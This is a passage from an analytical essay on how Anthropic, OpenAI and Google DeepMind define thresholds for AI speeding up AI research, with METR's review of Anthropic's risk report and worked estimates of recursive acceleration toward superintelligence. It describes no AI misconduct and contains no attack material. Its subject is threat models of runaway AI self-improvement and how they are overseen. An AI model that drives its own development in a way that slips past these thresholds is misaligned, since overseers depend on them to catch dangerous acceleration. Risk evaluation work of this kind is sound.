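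An earlier version of the policy referred to compressing two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant doubling the rate of progress, though readers could have taken it to mean doubling researchers' productivity. With Kwa's exponents, doubling researchers' productivity would make progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

The other two companies' frameworks also mix kinds of comparison. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 puts its lower threshold at the point where AI helps each researcher, relative to 2024, as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. Its higher threshold includes making a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 set a threshold at progress substantially faster than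 in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast.

| Threshold | Kind of comparison | Does it need equal steps? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: AI could replace all its researchers | milestone | no |
| Anthropic: double the rate expected without AI | same stretch | no |
| Anthropic: double the fastest earlier rate | different stretches | yes |
| OpenAI: like an engineer for every researcher | research labour | no, but it needs an exchange rate |
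| OpenAI: a generation in a fifth of the time | different stretches | yes |
| Google DeepMind: much faster than 2020–2024 | different stretches | yes |

OpenAI's example of a generation was the step from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models. Deciding whether a later step is as large requires the same kind of judgment that people disagreed about when GPT-5 came out.

### Had Anthropic reached two?

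According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the speed-up of less than two in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report compares the company's research with the same research done without AI, which makes it a same-stretch claim. Brinsa recounts that the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the warning threshold.

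METR later estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before October 2025, which is a historical comparison. METR also thinks AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, so we can roughly estimate how much faster progress is than it would be without AI. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI's own speed-up is then 2/1.2, or about 1.7. METR's central figures would therefore meet the threshold against the historical baseline but not against the no-AI baseline. These figures are too rough to settle the matter, because METR wouldn't have been surprised by a threefold pace, for which the same calculation gives 2.1.

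The historical baseline is uncertain too. Brinsa mentions that Anthropic may have had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later increase. The policy's baseline is the fastest earlier rate, so a comparison with an unusually slow period wouldn't be enough.

Cotra read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had just told investors, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. The threshold's wording, "observe or expect", allows this. That is sensible for a safety policy, which should take effect before the danger arrives, but it means the announcement is not a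 measurement of a twofold speed-up.

### Years ahead instead of orders of magnitude

Same-stretch speed-ups can also be used to state a version of the acceleration claim without a scale of intelligence, namely that AI's contribution to its own development keeps growing. Anthropic's estimates have moved in that direction. Kwa reports that in April 2026 Anthropic put AI's effect at "well short of" doubling the pace of progress, and Mowshowitz reports that by late September its estimate was a factor of at least 1.5. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

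Suppose a well-described superintelligent machine is ten years away without AI's help. If AI speeds up research by a constant factor of two, the machine arrives in five years. If the factor starts at two and doubles after each block of work that would have taken two years without AI, the five blocks take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months, and the machine arrives in just under two years. This calculation doesn't need a scale of intelligence, but it does need a forecast of how long the work would take without AI, and people disagree widely about that.

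Milestones can get further apart in time even as the speed-up from AI grows. If three successive stretches between milestones would have taken 2, 6 and 18 years without AI, and AI speeds them up by factors of 2, 4 and 8, they take 1, 1.5 and 2.25 years.

Even the most dramatic version of the hypothesis doesn't yield "orders of magnitude more intelligent", because nobody knows how to convert faster research into a multiple of intelligence. If research labour rose a thousandfold and computing power stayed the same, progress would be about 45 times as fast by Kwa's exponents, assuming they held that far outside anyone's experience. A year of research would then achieve what would otherwise have taken 45 years. That is a definite lead, and an alarming one if a single company or government had it.
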